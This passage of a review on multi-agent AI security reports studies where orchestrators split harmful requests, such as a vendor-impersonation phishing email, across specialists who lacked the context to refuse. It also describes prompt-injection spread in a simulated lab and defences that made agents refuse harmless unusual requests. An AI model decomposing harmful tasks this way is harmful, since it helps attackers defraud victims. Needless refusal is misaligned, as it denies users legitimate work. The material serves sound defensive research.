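In one browser task, the user asked for an email that impersonated a vendor to get confidential project details. The single agent refused. In the divided system, the orchestrator told one specialist to fill in the address, subject and message, and another to click "Send". Each call to a specialist started a new context containing only the orchestrator's instruction, so the specialists had little basis for refusing.

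Hagag and colleagues attribute the results mainly to this loss of context. That helps explain why the specialists complied, but not why the orchestrator did, since it had read the whole request and ran on the same model as the single agent. At the planning stage, GPT-4o refused 94% of the browser tasks with one executor and a loose plan, but 40% with two specialists.

The memory tests also suggest that missing context is only part of the explanation. When all the agents in the four-specialist browser system could see all of the others' actions and reasoning, the system completed 33% of the harmful tasks, compared with 31% before. The orchestrator's instructions to look at the page and choose the next specialist may have had more effect, since they could have drawn its attention away from the purpose of the request. None of the agents' instructions mentioned safety. Telling the orchestrator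 to judge the whole request first might restore many of the refusals, but Hagag and colleagues didn't test added safeguards.

#### Other models, networks and memory

The effect of specialists depended heavily on the model. The next table shows how often each model completed the harmful browser tasks.

| Model | One agent | Two specialists | Four specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% |
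| GPT-5 mini | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 40% | 37% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 42% | 35% |

GPT-5.4 also completed none of the malicious coding tasks when it worked alone or under an orchestrator, and it completed only 1.2% of them in a chain. Companies have since released newer versions of most of these models. The results suggest that better safety training can prevent most of the harm, but they don't support relying on it in systems where some agents run on a cheaper or older model.

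No network layout was safest in every setting. With GPT-4o, the star was the most dangerous for browser tasks and the chain was the most dangerous for coding tasks. Hagag and colleagues suggest that a harmful request comes to look like an ordinary specification as it passes along the coding chain from designer to programmer, reviewer and tester. Agents in the mesh could see the overall goal, which may be why they refused more browser tasks.

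Giving agents more memory didn't reliably help either. Shared memory reduced completed harmful coding tasks from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh but increased them from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance or scoring errors. After an initial round of corrections, the researchers checked 10% of the remaining records and found wrong scores in 7% of them. They corrected those scores. Similar errors probably remain in the unchecked records, but they can't explain the jump from 10% to 38%.

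Yang and colleagues warn that changing a system's architecture often changes several things at once, which makes it hard to identify the cause of a result. Here, for example, replacing the star with a chain also removed the orchestrator.

#### Lost refusals and blast radius

In these tests the attacker was the user, who was allowed to use every tool in the system. Least privilege can't protect against such a user, because the orchestrator will call whichever specialist the request needs. The study therefore measures how division affects refusals, not how far the damage from a compromised component would spread. Dividing a system could make it worse at refusing harmful requests but better at containing a planted instruction.

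A designer should consider which danger is greater. A public coding assistant has many users who might ask for malware, so lost refusals matter a great deal. For the online shop, the greater danger is tickets that try to get at other people's accounts. Hagag and colleagues left indirect prompt injection for later research, so we can't tell from their figures whether the shop should divide its agents.

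### The multi-agent security tax

Making agents more suspicious of each other can make it harder for an attack to spread between them, but they may then refuse legitimate requests too. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured this side effect in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. One agent managed the project, another controlled the robot, and the other five had other research roles. After the work had begun, the researchers sent one of those five a message designed to make the robot mix chemicals that would explode. For the attack to succeed, the instruction had to spread from that agent to the one controlling the robot.

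Peigné and colleagues tried two kinds of defence. One instructed the agent to beware of suspicious messages. The other, which they called a vaccine, gave the agent a false memory of safely handling an unrelated malicious request. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refused, and an active one, in which it also tried to stop the message from spreading.

In a separate test, the researchers gave individual agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many the agents carried out. The table gives averages over five OpenAI models.

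| Defence | Simulations with no explosion | Unusual harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the system safer but much less cooperative. In the worst case, a version of GPT-4o accepted 17% of the unusual requests, down from 92%. A drop that large would be a serious problem for the shop, because the orchestrator sometimes has a good reason to ask for an unusual refund.

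The vaccines had almost no such drawback, so the "tax" depended on the defence. But attackers can try to get around learned behaviour of this kind, and Peigné and colleagues used only 12 attack messages, none written to defeat a vaccine. Defences also affected models differently. The safety instructions made GPT-3.5 more vulnerable, and the active version cut the share of simulations that ended safely from 86% to 67%.

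The study didn't include a single agent with all the laboratory's tools, so it measures what is lost by protecting a divided system, not what is lost by dividing it. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that carrying out an odd request is only a rough measure of teamwork. All the models they tested are now old.

### What division costs

Dividing tools among agents doesn't necessarily make a system complete fewer tasks. When Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialists, task completion changed by between -4.1 and +5.2 percentage points, depending on the model, and none of the differences was clearly more than chance. The large losses came when they added CaMeL. Division therefore has little effect on task completion when agents can tell each other anything, but that is also when it protects least.

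Handoffs take time. A single agent needs about three model calls to refund a double charge: one to look up the account, one to request the refund and one to reply. The shop's four agents need about eight: one for the ticket reader to summarise the complaint, three for the orchestrator to make two requests and reply, and two for each of the other agents to use a tool and report back. At three seconds per call, the customer waits 24 seconds instead of nine. The delay is shorter when specialists can work at the same time, and the shop could also reduce it by replacing the refund agent with ordinary code.

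Lost context can be a bigger problem than delay. Suppose an AI system fixes bugs that strangers can report. Any report might contain planted instructions, so under strict separation the agent that edits the code can't read the reports. It may then not know what to fix.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) proposed a compromise. One agent reads the report and watches what the other is doing, but can't change anything. It sends short hints to the second agent, which edits the code without seeing the report. Since the first agent can see what the second has already tried, it can mention only what would help with the next step. The designer sets a maximum length for the hints, and a filter checks them for planted instructions. A lower limit leaves less room for both attacks and useful information.

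Hu and colleagues found that this design completed many tasks while preventing the attacks they tried. The design relies on their observation that attacks on the strongest models usually need long texts. If attackers find shorter texts that work, the length limit will protect less. Even a short hint that contains no instruction can be false, and could send the second agent to the wrong part of the program.

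Every new boundary also needs maintenance. For the CaMeL agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the exact format of each tool's output in advance. They call this a modest, one-time job, but somebody has to update the description whenever the tool changes. Message formats, lists of permitted senders and rules about what each agent may do need updating too. If nobody maintains them, the boundaries will gradually stop matching what the agents need, and developers may loosen them to keep the system working.

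### What one powerful agent costs

A single agent avoids these drawbacks and has some security advantages. It sees a user's whole request, so it has the best chance of detecting a harmful one. It can also read the evidence itself. In Wang and Mannby's experiment, the strong model detected forgeries that it often missed when it relied on a cheaper model's report. A company that can afford to run its best model on everything might reasonably prefer one well-defended agent to five weaker ones.

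The drawback of an undivided system is that every piece of outside text reaches a model that can use every tool. An attacker who compromises that model doesn't have to find a specialist or get past a boundary. The model therefore has to resist attacks in every message, and even a 0.5% failure rate, the lowest in the public competition, adds up over many attempts. After a successful attack, responders can't shut down the compromised part and keep the rest running.

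A designer can reduce the danger without adding agents by giving the single agent only the functions its current task needs. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a test of this idea on AgentDojo, in which seL4, a small operating-system kernel, enforced which functions the agent could call. In the expected-loss model, an agent that could reach only a fifth of the system during any one task would have an expected loss of 1% per attack, less than half that of five agents with one exposed.

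This works best when trusted software can determine what a task needs before the agent reads anything from outside. The shop could limit a single agent with the same single-order tokens, because its website can identify the order a logged-in customer is complaining about. An assistant asked to "deal with this morning's email" is harder to restrict, because nobody knows which tools it will need until something has read the messages. A separate reader is more useful there, if what it passes on can't easily carry an attack.
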